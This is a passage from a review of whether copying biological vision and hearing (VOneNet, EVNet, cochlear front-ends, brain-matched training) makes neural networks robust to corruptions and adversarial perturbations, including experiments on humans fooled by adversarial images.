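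*Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, 2018) looked for a weaker effect. The researchers added a first layer to some of ten networks that blurred pictures roughly as the eye does, then built perturbations that fooled all ten at once. Thirty-eight people saw each picture for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by flashes of random patterns, and chose between two labels such as "cat" and "dog". The perturbations could change each pixel value by up to 32 steps out of 255, so they were visible, but people with unlimited time generally still recognised the original object.

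A perturbation might cause errors just by making a picture harder to see. As a control, Elsayed and colleagues added the same perturbation upside down, which kept its size the same but hardly affected the networks. People made more mistakes with the upright version. In another test, both available answers were wrong. For example, people might see an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog" and have to choose between "cat" and "dog". They chose the targeted label more often than chance, especially when they answered quickly, so the perturbation didn't merely degrade the picture but also pushed their choices towards that label.

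Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) found in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* that much smaller changes can also affect people's judgements without a time limit. For example, a participant might see two altered copies of a picture of an omelette and be asked which looked more like a cat. One copy was perturbed towards "cat" and the other towards a different category. When pixel values changed by at most two steps, people picked the copy perturbed towards the category they were asked about on 52% of trials. A network that was not used to make the perturbations picked that copy on 85.3%.

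The 52% result is statistically reliable, with almost 400 participants, but it is a slight bias in a forced choice, not a clear misidentification like mistaking a panda for a gibbon. People made relatively few errors when naming what was in a picture, even with changes of 16 steps. Some of the effect in the brief-viewing experiment may have come from perturbations that hid useful details. When Veerabadran and colleagues ran a cat-and-dog version without a time limit, people still made errors on 13.5% of the attacked pictures and 8.9% of the controls.

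In experiments by Veerabadran and colleagues, people found perturbations from a transformer more convincing than those from a convolutional network, even though convolution is closer to the anatomy of the visual system. A network can therefore share people's weaknesses without closely copying the brain's architecture. The researchers think these shared weaknesses come from statistical patterns in natural images that both people and networks have picked up.

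Attacks on robust networks affect people more strongly. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) altered pictures of animals and showed each for a fifth of a second to people who then chose among nine categories. Perturbations generated with an ordinary ResNet-50 had little effect. With perturbations from an adversarially trained ResNet-50 and an ℓ2 budget of 30, people chose a category other than the original about 90% of the time. When the perturbations targeted a particular category, people chose it about 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Showing the pictures for longer, up to 0.8 seconds, made little difference.

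Whether these people were fooled is debatable. A budget of 30 allows changes of about 20 steps in every pixel value, and Guo and colleagues note that an attacker with a budget above 20 can fool people by pasting in a new object. Blending in a photograph from the target category had no effect at the same budget, so the robust network had found much more efficient changes. But if those changes draw a crab over a dog, the result is still a picture of a crab, and people who report a crab are hardly mistaken. The experiment is better evidence that adversarial training brings a network's sensitivities closer to ours. Both networks had the same architecture, so the difference between them came from training. Gaziv and colleagues do not claim that human vision becomes robust in the same way.

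Other researchers have asked whether people can make sense of the images that fool machines. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) found that people could often predict a network's label, even for pictures that looked like television static. In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) attribute much of this agreement to educated guesses based on colour and other superficial features, made easier by a short list of possible answers. When they controlled for such factors, agreement fell almost to chance.

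Even robust networks classify some images very differently from people. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures, each designed to make two robust classifiers disagree. On the pictures that targeted it, each of four classifiers matched people's choices only about half the time, no better than guessing. On pictures that targeted other classifiers, the match was 65–72%. A person's answer matched the majority choice of other people about 86% of the time.

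Much of a classifier's disadvantage in this experiment thus came from being the target, and no experiment has targeted an individual person in the same way. An individual could have weaknesses that nobody else shares and that no current method would find. The evidence indicates that people strongly resist small perturbations designed for ordinary networks, but we don't know how well they would resist attacks designed for their own brains.

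### What is present before experience

Developmental studies can separate the effects of inheritance from those of learning, which experiments on adults cannot do. However, most developmental studies measure recognition or wiring rather than robustness to fog or adversarial attacks.

In many mammals, the visual system is active before the eyes open. Waves of spontaneous activity sweep across the retina, and because neighbouring cells fire together, the developing brain can use this timing to identify which cells are neighbours. Disrupting the waves in mice makes the brain's map of the retina less precise, which isolates the effect of neural activity from that of light. *Retinal waves prime visual motion detection by simulating future optic flow* (Ge and colleagues, 2021) found that shortly before mice open their eyes, the waves tend to travel in the direction that images will later move when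 the animal walks forward. In effect, the genome supplies some training data as well as wiring rules, which helps because it has limited space to list connections.

Controlled rearing tests what an animal can perceive after a small, known amount of visual experience. For *Newborn chickens generate invariant object representations at the onset of visual object recognition*, Wood (2013) hatched chicks in darkness and raised them in chambers where the only objects appeared on screens. During its first week, each chick saw one virtual object, rotating through a limited range of views. Chicks become attached to the first conspicuous object they see, so Wood could test recognition by showing that object on one screen and an unfamiliar one on the other. The chicks tended to stay near their own object even when it appeared from new viewpoints.

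A single object was enough to produce robustness to this one kind of distribution shift, but the chicks had a week in which to learn. In *The development of invariant object recognition requires visual experience with temporally smooth objects*, Wood and Wood (2018) found that chicks failed to develop this ability if the object's views didn't follow one another smoothly. The ability therefore depends on experience of smooth motion, though the chicks may have inherited a readiness to learn from it.

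Deprivation experiments instead remove one kind of experience from an otherwise normal upbringing. In *Single-cell responses in striate cortex of kittens deprived of vision in one eye* (1963), Wiesel and Hubel closed one eye of newborn kittens for two to three months. Afterwards, hardly any neurons in the first visual area of the cortex responded to that eye, whereas in a normal cat most respond to both eyes. Closing an adult cat's eye had no comparable effect.

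In the same year, Hubel and Wiesel reported that very young kittens with no visual experience already had neurons that responded to both eyes, and some that preferred edges at particular angles. The closed eye had evidently lost connections that were there at the start. A deficit after deprivation can mean either that experience builds an ability or that it merely maintains one, and researchers have to examine newborns to tell which.

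Whether monkeys' preference for faces is innate is also less clear than Zador suggests. His example of monkeys that preferred faces on first seeing them comes from Sugita (2008), who kept infant monkeys from seeing any face for six months to two years in *Face perception in monkeys reared with no exposure to faces*. In *Seeing faces is necessary for face-domain formation*, Arcaro and colleagues (2017) studied three monkeys whose caretakers wore masks. These monkeys did not prefer to look at faces, and their brains lacked the patches that normally respond to faces, although they had patches for other categories and a normal map of the visual field. Monkeys do not seem to need to see faces to develop this coarse map, but they do seem to need to see them to keep face patches, and perhaps to form them.

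Children born with cataracts, which cloud the lens and block patterned vision, provide some of the best human evidence. In *Early visual experience and face processing*, Le Grand and colleagues (2001) tested 14 people who had their cataracts removed at two to six months of age. At least nine years later, they were as good as other people at telling apart faces with different eyes and mouths, but had trouble when only the spacing between the features differed. Years of later practice had not made up for a few missing months, which shows that the timing of visual experience matters.

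In *Impact of early visual experience on later usage of color cues*, Vogelsang and colleagues (2024) studied ten children who had gained sight long after birth, testing them months or years after their surgery. Removing the colour from pictures made these children much worse at recognising objects but had no such effect on normally sighted children of the same age. Tolerance of missing colour therefore appears to depend on early experience. The researchers propose that newborns see colour poorly and learn to do without it, while the late-sighted children started with more mature colour vision and came to rely on it. This explanation is plausible but not proven, because the study included only ten children and prolonged blindness may have had other effects. Similar ideas have inspired staged training for artificial neural networks.

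### Machines with an infant's experience

Researchers can't remove an animal's innate structure to see how much the animal could learn without it. They can come closer to that test by giving an artificial neural network few built-in assumptions and training it on roughly the same visual input that a young animal receives.

In *Learning high-level visual representations from a child's perspective without strong inductive biases*, Orhan and Lake (2024) trained networks without labels on 200 hours of video from a camera worn by one child over about two years. Across a range of tests, the best network reached on average about 70% of the performance of a strong network trained on ImageNet. The networks learned broad categories and could roughly locate objects, and video from two other children gave similar results.

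A fairly general learner can therefore learn a good deal about objects from data from a child's surroundings, without any specific knowledge of faces or shapes. But the camera recorded what a child had turned towards, so the child's tendencies, innate or learned, had already helped select the data. And because 200 hours is a small fraction of what a two-year-old has seen, it is hard to say whether closing the remaining gap would take better priors or just more video.

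Pandey, Wood and Wood (2023) avoided part of this problem in *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?*, because they knew everything the chicks in the rearing experiments had seen. They rebuilt the chambers in a video-game engine, recorded the view of a virtual chick moving around in them, and trained vision transformers on the images. The training used no labels, and taught the transformers to form similar representations of images recorded close together in time. The transformers learned to recognise the object from new viewpoints, as the chicks had.

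Transformers have a reputation for needing a lot of data, so their success with one object in a bare chamber is striking. They had help that the chicks lacked, because the researchers used labels to train a simple classifier to read the object's identity from the network. The use of time is also a prior, and a well-chosen one, because real chicks fail without smooth motion. The result undermines the argument that chicks must inherit specific knowledge of objects because they learn from so little. It doesn't show that real chicks start out as blank as the transformers. Recognising an object from a new angle is also different from recognising it through noise or under adversarial attack.

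## Does copying the early visual system make a network more robust?

What an adult animal inherited is hard to separate from what it learned, but researchers can more easily build part of an animal's visual system into a network, keep that part fixed, and measure whether the network becomes more robust. They usually copy the earliest stages, in which signals from the retina pass through the lateral geniculate nucleus (LGN), a relay deep in the brain, to the primary visual cortex (V1). Physiologists have recorded from neurons at these stages for decades, and fairly simple equations describe much of what the neurons do.

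### A fixed model of the visual cortex

The best-known design of this kind, VOneNet, came out of a correlation. In *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness*, Dapello, Marques and colleagues (2020) measured how well 30 networks predicted the responses of 102 neurons in macaque V1. Networks that predicted the neurons better also kept more of their accuracy under very small attacks (r = 0.85, where 1 would be a perfect relationship). This correlation doesn't show that resembling V1 makes a network robust, because robustness could just as well produce the resemblance. The three networks that had been through adversarial training predicted V1 better than all the others. The researchers therefore put a simulated V1 at the front of networks and tested whether it made them more robust.

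VOneNet replaces the first block of an ordinary network with a fixed model of V1. The model contains 512 Gabor filters, which are small patches of stripes that fade out towards the edges:

$$g(x,y)=\exp\!\Big(-\frac{x'^2}{2\sigma_x^2}-\frac{y'^2}{2\sigma_y^2}\Big)\cos(2\pi f x'+\varphi)$$

Here *x*′ and *y*′ are positions across and along the stripes, σₓ and σᵧ set the size of the patch, *f* is the number of stripes per degree of visual field (the spatial frequency), and φ shifts the stripes sideways. Each filter responds most to edges or stripes that match its angle and width. Dapello and colleagues drew the angles, frequencies and sizes at random from distributions that physiologists had measured in monkeys.

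The filters feed two kinds of unit, named after two kinds of V1 neuron. A simple cell applies ReLU to the output of one filter. A complex cell takes two filters whose stripes are a quarter of a cycle apart, squares both outputs and adds them. When matching stripes appear in the picture, one output is proportional to cos θ and the other to sin θ, where θ depends on the position of the stripes. Since cos²θ + sin²θ = 1, the complex cell's response stays the same when the stripes move slightly. The response is also the same whether an edge goes from light to dark or from dark to light.

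The last component is noise. A V1 neuron produces a different number of electrical pulses each time the animal sees the same picture, and the variance of that number is roughly equal to its mean. VOneNet imitates this by adding random noise to every unit, with a variance equal to the unit's activation. Dapello and colleagues scaled the average response to 0.324 pulses, which is what V1 neurons produce in 25 milliseconds, so the noise at that response has a standard deviation of √0.324 ≈ 0.57, more than the response itself. The back-end therefore has to combine many units instead of depending on any single one. It trains on ImageNet in the usual way, with the noise switched on.

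### Adding the retina and the relay

Piper and colleagues built EVNet, a network that puts a model of the retina and LGN in front of the V1 model. A picture passes through four fixed steps before it reaches the Gabor filters.

The first step is light adaptation, which subtracts the picture's average brightness from every pixel and divides by that average:

$$x_{\text{LA}}=\frac{x-\bar{x}}{\bar{x}}$$

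This removes the overall level of light. If a camera halves its exposure, *x* and the average both halve, so the result doesn't change. Fog adds light instead of multiplying it. Adding the same amount *a* to every pixel doesn't change the numerator but raises the denominator to *x̄* + *a*, so the foggy picture comes out with less contrast.

The second step filters the picture with a difference of Gaussians, a narrow bump minus a broader and shallower one:

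$$w(x,y)=\exp\!\Big(-\frac{x^2+y^2}{r_c^2}\Big)-\frac{k_s}{k_c}\exp\!\Big(-\frac{x^2+y^2}{r_s^2}\Big)$$

The centre has radius *r*꜀ and the surround radius *r*ₛ, and the ratio *k*ₛ/*k*꜀ sets how strongly the surround opposes the centre. An evenly lit patch of sky excites both, and their effects largely cancel, while a spot or an edge produces a strong response. The filter therefore removes much of what changes slowly across a picture. It also removes some of the finest detail, including noise, because the centre averages over neighbouring pixels. EVNet has three such filters for colour contrasts (red against green, green against red and blue against yellow), modelled on the LGN's P cells, and a coarser one without colour, modelled on its M cells. The P-cell filters have a centre radius of about 1.3 pixels and a surround radius of about 9.

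Contrast normalisation comes third. It divides each response by the typical strength of the responses around it:

$$x_{\text{CN}}=\frac{x_{\text{DoG}}}{\Big(c_{50}+\sqrt{x_{\text{DoG}}^2 * w_{\text{CN}}}\Big)^{n}}$$

The asterisk stands for a local average weighted by a Gaussian *w*, and *c*₅₀ and *n* control how strongly the division acts. The division reduces differences in contrast between parts of a picture. For example, if the filter responses are around 0.2 in a hazy region and 0.8 in a clear one, EVNet's settings shrink this fourfold difference to about 2.7-fold in the P pathway and 1.9-fold in the M pathway.

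Finally, EVNet adds noise, once here and again after the V1 stage, calibrated so that the total matches the variability of V1 neurons.

Piper and colleagues chose the settings of these steps to match measurements of six properties of LGN cells, such as the size of the centre and the surround. They didn't tune the settings for robustness. The match is only partial. For example, one measure of the area that excites a P cell came out at 0.094 degrees instead of the measured 0.236.

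Designers also have to decide how many degrees of the visual field a photograph covers, because physiologists measure filters in degrees rather than pixels. VOneNet treats an ImageNet picture as 8 degrees wide and EVNet treats it as 7. *Explicitly Modeling Pre-Cortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness* (2024) used 2 degrees and new limits on the spatial frequencies for Tiny ImageNet, whose pictures are much smaller. The front-end is fixed during training, but designers adjust it to the data beforehand.

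### What the front-ends gain and lose

Piper and colleagues trained an ordinary ResNet-50, EVNet and their own version of VOneNet on ImageNet. They compared the networks on unaltered pictures, the 75 corruptions of ImageNet-C, five sets of renditions such as cartoons and sketches, and adversarial attacks. The table gives accuracy in percent, with shape bias in the last column. Its last three rows involve PRIME, a data augmentation method.

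| Network | Unaltered | Corruptions | Renditions | Attacks | Shape bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 75.4 | 38.8 | 33.4 | 8.3 | 18.8 |
| VOneNet | 72.9 | 40.4 | 37.1 | 26.1 | 31.6 |
| EVNet | 70.4 | 41.9 | 38.1 | 28.3 | 48.9 |
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained | 62.4 | 32.5 | 39.5 | 31.3 | – |
| ResNet-50 with PRIME | 76.0 | 52.6 | 42.8 | 14.3 | – |
| VOneNet with PRIME | 74.0 | 53.4 | 44.3 | 28.7 | – |
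| EVNet with PRIME | 72.0 | 53.2 | 44.2 | 30.7 | – |

The largest improvement is under attack, where accuracy more than triples on average across twelve kinds of attack, with four budgets for each of three ways of measuring the size of a change. Accuracy depends heavily on the budget. The smallest ℓ∞ budget lets the attacker shift each pixel value by a quarter of one step on the 255-step scale, a change too small for an ordinary image file to store. At that budget ResNet-50 gets 23.4% right and EVNet 62.7%. At one full step the figures are 0.4% and 38.8%. At four steps, the limit that RobustBench uses for ImageNet, EVNet gets 3.0% right, and at sixteen it gets nothing right. EVNet averages 53.8% across the six weakest attacks and 2.7% across the six strongest.

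The front-end greatly widens the region around each picture in which the network's answer is stable, but the region is still tiny. The widening would do little to stop an attacker who is allowed changes of the standard size. Some adversarially trained classifiers still get about half of their answers right under attacks of that size.

The gain on corruptions is much smaller, about three points, and uneven. EVNet is more accurate than ResNet-50 on noise (39.6% against 29.2%), blur (37.5% against 34.6%) and digital damage such as pixelation (53.5% against 49.5%). On weather, which includes snow, frost, fog and brightness, accuracy falls with each added biological stage, from 36.1% for ResNet-50 to 32.6% for VOneNet and 30.6% for EVNet.

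Machiraju, Choung and colleagues (2022) independently compared VOneNet and other biologically inspired networks with ordinary counterparts in *Empirical Advocacy of Bio-inspired Models for Robust Image Recognition*. VOneNet's accuracy was 13 percentage points higher on pixelated pictures, but 13 points lower in fog (30.4% against 43.4%) and 8 points lower when contrast was low. Averaged over all 15 corruptions, its accuracy was almost the same as the ordinary network's (38.2% against 38.1%). The researchers say that biologically inspired models perform excellently on fog and contrast, but this is true of VOneNet only in comparison with adversarially trained networks, which got fewer than one foggy picture in ten right.

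Noise in the front-end may partly explain the poor results on fog. When the variance of the noise equals the activation, the signal-to-noise ratio is the square root of the activation, so it halves if fog cuts the responses to a quarter. EVNet's contrast normalisation should counteract this, but removing it hardly changed accuracy on weather corruptions, so it evidently does little in practice.

The results on renditions suggest that a network that relies more on shape may not be better at recognising drawings. EVNet follows shape in nearly half of the cue-conflict decisions, and it is 13 points better than ResNet-50 on pictures turned into coloured pencil drawings. But its accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch is 22.7%, slightly below ResNet-50's 23.3%, even though the sketches have hardly any texture to mislead it.

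The same pattern appears with other back-ends. Putting the biological stages in front of EfficientNet-B0, a compact network that an automated search had optimised for ordinary ImageNet pictures, raised accuracy on corruptions from 30.3% to 34.1% and under the six weakest attacks from 20.9% to 45.6%. Accuracy on weather corruptions fell again, from 29.1% to 24.3%. Accuracy on unaltered pictures fell by nearly seven points, more than with ResNet-50. Piper and colleagues suspect that a back-end so closely fitted to normal pictures adapts less well to unfamiliar input.

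### Front-ends and augmentation together

A designer who mainly cares about corruptions can do far better by changing the training data. PRIME (Modas et al., 2022) alters the training pictures with random transformations that are as varied as possible while leaving the object recognisable. With PRIME, an ordinary ResNet-50 reaches 52.6% on corrupted pictures and loses nothing on unaltered ones, whereas EVNet without PRIME reaches 41.9% and loses five points on unaltered pictures.

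How much EVNet's front-end adds to PRIME augmentation depends on the kind of robustness. On corruptions, the front-end adds 3.1 points without PRIME but only 0.6 with it, so augmentation already provides most of the same benefit. Under attack, the front-end adds 20 points without PRIME and 16.4 with it. Augmentation does little against attacks, so the front-end provides robustness that the training doesn't, though still mostly against tiny perturbations.

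Piper and colleagues describe the combination as synergistic, which is too strong, because the two methods together gain less than the sum of their separate gains. They also report that EVNet with PRIME beats PRIME alone by 6.2 points on an overall robustness score. That score averages the results for corruptions, renditions and attacks. Nearly all of the difference comes from attacks, so a different weighting would change it.

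The retina and LGN stages are hard to justify once PRIME is in use. VOneNet with PRIME matches EVNet with PRIME on corruptions and renditions, and is two points worse under attack but two points better on unaltered pictures. The comparison among the three PRIME networks is fair because they all had the same extra training, 50 passes through the data after the normal 50. Networks without PRIME did not get those extra passes, so comparing them with the PRIME networks is less fair.

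### Which biological parts matter?

To test which parts of EVNet's front-end contribute to its robustness, Piper and colleagues removed one part at a time and trained each resulting version twice. They tested these versions on corruptions and the six weakest attacks. On those attacks, ResNet-50 scores 16.4% and VOneNet 50.5%.

| Part removed from EVNet | Unaltered | Corruptions | Weak attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
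| None | 70.5 | 41.9 | 53.8 |
| P cells | 60.7 | 34.9 | 46.7 |
| M cells | 70.3 | 42.2 | 54.0 |
| Light adaptation | 69.8 | 40.4 | 55.1 |
| Contrast normalisation | 70.7 | 41.7 | 53.5 |
| Retina and LGN noise | 72.6 | 41.9 | 48.5 |
| V1 stage | 71.6 | 42.7 | 51.8 |

Several parts of the network contribute little. It does equally well without M cells or contrast normalisation. Removing the whole V1 stage lowers the score under attack by two points but slightly improves all the others, so the Gabor filters that made VOneNet robust add little once a simpler set of filters precedes them. The P cells do matter, but they carry all the colour and the finer detail, and losing both would hurt almost any network.

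For the noise row, Piper and colleagues removed the noise from the retina and LGN stage and increased the noise after V1 to compensate, so the total stayed realistic and only its position changed. This version of EVNet did slightly worse under attack than VOneNet. EVNet's advantage over VOneNet therefore seems to depend more on adding noise early than on the extra filtering.

Noise is even more important in the original VOneNet. When Dapello and colleagues removed it, accuracy fell by 30.6 points under weak attacks, but rose by 1.5 points on corrupted pictures and 2.6 on unaltered ones. Adding the same kind of noise after the first block of an ordinary ResNet-50 gave less than half of VOneNet's total improvement, so noise seems to help much more after Gabor filters than after learned ones.

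Adding noise to the pixels themselves does very little to protect a network against attacks, as Goodfellow and colleagues found with digits. Dapello and colleagues found the same for a network trained on noise chosen to be especially harmful. Its accuracy under weak attacks was 17.3%, compared with 16.4% for a plain ResNet-50, although it performed very well on corrupted images.

Removing other parts of VOneNet also affected its performance under attacks and corruptions differently. Without complex cells, the network lost 4.5 points under attack and none on corruptions. Without simple cells, it lost 4.8 points on corruptions and only 2 under attack. Removing the filters for fine stripes made it worse under attack but better on corruptions, especially noise and blur. A part of the visual system can thus protect against one kind of change but make no difference to another, or even make the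 network more vulnerable to it. The survey *Improving deep learning with prior knowledge and cognitive models* (2024) describes one response, an ensemble of V1 models that each specialise in a different kind of damage.

Evans, Malhotra and Bowers reported in *Biological convolutions improve DNN robustness to noise and generalisation* (2022) that a network became more robust when its first layer used fixed filters like those of early vision, such as Gabor filters. This supports using filters of that general shape, though perhaps any bank of fixed filters would work and biology only suggests a convenient one. A designer still has to choose the exact mixture of filter sizes and frequencies.

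Barbulescu, Marques and Oliveira (2023), in *Matching the Neuronal Representations of V1 is Necessary to Improve Robustness*, tested whether the mixture of filter properties matters. They trained two versions of VOneNet without noise on Tiny ImageNet. One drew its filter properties from the monkey distributions, and the other drew each property evenly and independently from the same range. The biological version did better on all 15 corruptions. In relative terms, its accuracy on corrupted pictures was 7.85% higher than an ordinary network's, and the uniform version's was 8.72% lower than the biological version's. The uniform version was therefore about as accurate on corrupted pictures as a network without a V1 model.

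In monkeys, filter size and spatial frequency are related, so drawing them independently produces combinations that are rare in V1, including very small filters tuned to very fine detail. These filters respond strongly, so they have a large influence on the later layers. Both versions had similar numbers of fine-detail filters overall, so the biological version's advantage did not come simply from blurring the picture.

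This is good evidence that the mixture can matter, but "necessary" in the title overstates the result. Dapello and colleagues made the same swap on full ImageNet, with noise, and lost 1.1 points on corruptions and none under attack. Drawing each property independently is also only one alternative to the biological mixture, and a fairly simple one. An engineer might find another that works as well or better.

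### Could the noise be hiding the gradient?

Noise provides most of VOneNet's resistance to attack, but it is also a well-known cause of gradient masking. A noisy network's gradient changes each time it is calculated, so an attack that relies on one calculation per step may move in inconsistent directions and fail.

The usual adjustment is to run the network *k* times on the same picture and average the gradients, so that the noise mostly cancels:

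$$\nabla f \approx \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\nabla_i f$$

Both teams did this with *k* = 10 at every step of every attack. When Piper and colleagues raised *k* to 64 in a check on 500 pictures, the network's accuracy fell only slightly. Running the attack for more than about 32 steps also had little further effect, which suggests that it was already close to its full strength. In both studies, larger budgets eventually brought accuracy to zero, which might not have happened so reliably if the gradients had been useless to the attacker.

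Dapello and colleagues also trained VOneNet with noise and then switched the noise off, both while they calculated the attack and when the network gave its answer. More than half of the gain in robustness remained, even though there was no longer any randomness to obscure the gradient. The noise evidently works mainly during training, by forcing the back-end to learn features that survive it. Piper and colleagues noticed a related effect in EVNet. Averaging the signals from several noisy runs just after the front-end, which cancels much of the noise, generally lowered accuracy, probably because the back-end had adapted to noisy input.

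The rest of VOneNet's gain depends on noise during the attack, and some of it could be masking. Piper and colleagues also used projected gradient descent for all their attacks on EVNet. A more independent check would be an attack that uses no gradients, or one that uses perturbations computed on a noise-free copy of the network.

Tiago Marques co-wrote the VOneNet, EVNet and matched-filter studies, so much of the positive evidence comes from one circle of researchers. Machiraju and colleagues, who had no part in those studies, attacked VOneNet and three other biologically inspired networks with a stronger version of projected gradient descent that adjusts its own step size. Accuracy fell at least three points below what the original researchers had reported, with the largest drop in a network other than VOneNet. The main finding held up, since these networks still rivalled adversarially trained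 ones at the smallest attack budgets, but they fell behind when the attack could change each pixel value by four or eight steps. The test predates EVNet, so it did not cover that newer design.

Two other networks in that test copied different features of vision, and both improved more over their own baselines on corrupted pictures than VOneNet did. One imitated the eye's fovea by sampling each picture around several points of focus. Its average accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 pictures rose from 66.9% to 75.5%, mostly because of gains on blurred and pixelated ones. The other used feedback, in which later layers repeatedly reconstruct and correct the signals in earlier ones. Its average rose from 67.5% to 77.9%, and its accuracy on low-contrast pictures rose from 59.9% to 90.1%. VOneNet gets worse on low contrast and fog, so feedback may help in ways that a fixed first stage cannot. However,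 these two results come from tiny pictures in ten categories, while VOneNet was tested on ImageNet, which is harder.

### Training a network to respond like a brain

Researchers can record from a brain and train a network to respond similarly, instead of writing down equations for V1. This method lies between building structure in and learning it, because all the weights stay free to change but the recordings supply part of the training objective.

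Li, Brendel and colleagues (2019), in *Learning From Brains How to Regularize Machines*, did this with mice. They showed the animals 5,100 grey photographs while recording from thousands of neurons in V1. For every pair of photographs *i* and *j*, they calculated how similar the two patterns of activity were, on a scale from −1 to 1. They then trained a ResNet-18 to classify grey CIFAR-10 pictures and, at the same time, to reproduce those similarities in its own layers:

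$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \alpha\,\big[\operatorname{arctanh} S_{ij}^{\text{CNN}} - \operatorname{arctanh} S_{ij}^{\text{neural}}\big]^2$$

The first term is the ordinary loss for wrong labels. The second penalises the network when the similarity between its responses to two photographs differs from the similarity between the mouse's neural responses to them, and α sets the weight of this penalty. The arctanh function stretches the scale near its ends, so that differences between very similar pictures carry more weight. The raw recordings were too erratic to serve as a target, so the team first trained a separate model to predict the neurons' responses from the photographs and used its cleaner predictions instead.

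At the highest level of random noise, the mouse-trained network classified about 50% of pictures correctly, compared with about 20% for the same network without the penalty. Li and colleagues also tried two other targets, the mouse similarities in shuffled order and the similarities from a layer of another artificial network. Both helped somewhat, but less than the unshuffled mouse similarities, so the content of the recordings contributed to the improvement.

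The evidence on attacks is weaker. The smallest perturbation that changed the ordinary network's label was typically 0.64 of a step per pixel value. This rose to 0.87 with the mouse data and to 0.77 with the shuffled data, so a target with no meaningful content produced more than half of the gain. An adversarially trained network withstood about 7.4 steps. Li and colleagues think gradient masking is unlikely because one family of attacks, which changes a few pixels by any amount, worked equally well on all their networks.

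Machiraju and colleagues found that matching a mouse's V1 made a network more robust to noise but less robust to some other corruptions. The mouse-trained network scored 66.4% on pictures with Gaussian noise, compared with 41.3% for its baseline. But it scored only 71.8% on out-of-focus pictures, where the baseline scored 82.3%, and 71.6% in fog, where the baseline scored 88.3%. Over all 15 corruptions it averaged 70.6%, slightly less than the baseline's 72.3%. Mice have much poorer eyesight than primates, so monkeys seem to be the better model. The survey of prior knowledge in deep learning describes a network called MTL-Monkey, which was trained jointly on ImageNet and recordings from macaque V1. It seemed to rely more on the important regions of a picture and less on irrelevant perturbations.

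All of this work assumes that a network which responds more like a brain will be more robust. McNeal and Ratan Murty (2025), in *Targeted Perturbations Reveal Brain-Like Local Coding Axes in Robustified, but Not Standard*, give a reason to doubt this. They used 14 pre-trained networks to predict activity in human brain regions that respond to faces, bodies and scenes. The networks were about equally accurate, but perturbations too small for people to notice could drastically change their predictions, for instance pushing the predicted response to a face far outside its normal range. Adversarially trained networks were similarly accurate and much steadier. A network can therefore match a brain's responses to ordinary photographs and still behave quite differently on slightly altered ones.

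Among the front-ends, too, a closer match to V1 does not always come with more robustness. VOneNet explains the activity of V1 neurons about equally well with and without noise, but its accuracy under weak attacks differs by 30 points between the two versions. Of the versions of EVNet with a part removed, the one without P cells matched the known properties of V1 neurons most closely and had by far the highest shape bias, at 77.8%, but it was the least accurate on corruptions, on renditions and under attack.

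## Do biological designs for hearing and smell make machines more robust?

Engineers copied the ear long before the visual cortex, so many speech recognisers already have a front-end loosely modelled on biology. The cochlea, a spiral tube in the inner ear, sorts sound by frequency. High notes make one end of its inner membrane vibrate most and low notes the other, so each nerve fibre carries mainly one narrow band of frequencies.

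The cochlea also compresses the range of sound levels by amplifying faint sounds much more than loud ones. The loudest sounds people can bear have about a million times the pressure of the faintest they can hear. If the response grew as the pressure to the power of 0.3, for instance, that range would shrink to about 63-fold. Gain control adjusts the amplification to the current level of sound.

### Fixed filters and learned ones

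The usual engineered imitation is the mel filterbank. Software cuts a recording into short slices, measures the energy at each frequency, adds it up within a few dozen bands and takes the logarithm. The bands follow the mel scale, an estimate of how far apart two tones sound to people:

$$m = 2595\,\log_{10}\!\Big(1+\frac{f}{700}\Big)$$

The step from 100 to 200 hertz covers 133 mels, while the step from 5,000 to 5,100 hertz covers only 20, so the bands are narrow at low frequencies and wide at high ones.

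The logarithm makes changes in volume easy to remove. Doubling the energy in every band adds the same number to each output, and a later stage can subtract it. Background noise is harder to remove because it adds energy to the bands instead of multiplying what is there. If two bands have energies of 1 and 100 and noise adds 10 to both, they become 11 and 110, and the ratio between them falls from 100 to 10.

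In *LEAF*, Zeghidour, Teboul and colleagues (2021) replaced these fixed steps with filters, compression and normalisation learned along with the rest of the network. They report that this front-end beat mel filterbanks across eight tasks involving speech, music, other sounds and animal calls. *EfficientLEAF* (2022) presents a faster version, but its subtitle includes the words "of Questionable Use". Even if these gains in accuracy hold up, they are not evidence of robustness to noise. A learned filter can fit the training recordings more closely than a mel band can, which might help or hurt when the background changes.

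### Noise in an artificial cochlea

Random noise gave VOneNet, the network with a simulated visual cortex, most of its resistance to attack. Dapello, Feather and colleagues (2021) tried the same idea in hearing in *Neural Population Geometry Reveals the Role of Stochasticity in Robust Perception*. Their network adds Gaussian noise to a cochleagram, a fixed simulation of the cochlea's output over time. The result goes to a trainable ResNet-50, whose task is to identify which of 793 words occurs in the middle of a two-second clip. The attacks altered the sound wave within an ℓ∞ limit and averaged eight noisy gradients at every step.

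The researchers had no suitable recordings from the ear to set the amount of noise, so they tried several levels. Accuracy under attack rose with the noise up to a point and then fell. At the best level, the network did only slightly worse than an adversarially trained one with the same cochleagram. As with VOneNet, a network trained with noise was still significantly more robust when the noise was switched off for the attack and the test, so gradient masking can't be the whole explanation.

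Dapello and colleagues also studied how noise protects the network. A noisy network represents the same sound slightly differently each time, so its representations form a cloud instead of a point. If an attack shifts the representation by a tenth of the noise's standard deviation, even the best possible rule could tell an attacked example from a clean one only 52% of the time, compared with 93% for a shift of three standard deviations. When they trained a simple classifier to separate the two clouds, its accuracy fell as the attacks got smaller. More noise hides larger attacks, but it also makes the clouds of different words overlap, which explains why robustness peaks at a middle level of noise.

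This experiment is good evidence that noise makes the network more robust, but little evidence that imitating the ear does. The network without noise had the same cochleagram and was less robust, so the cochlear filters alone did not provide the protection. The experiment does not show whether noise would work equally well after mel bands or learned filters. It tested attacks, not ordinary background sounds, and people can often hear the attacks that succeed on audio. It also does not independently confirm the work on vision, since Dapello and Marques worked on both.

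### How speech recognisers cope with noise

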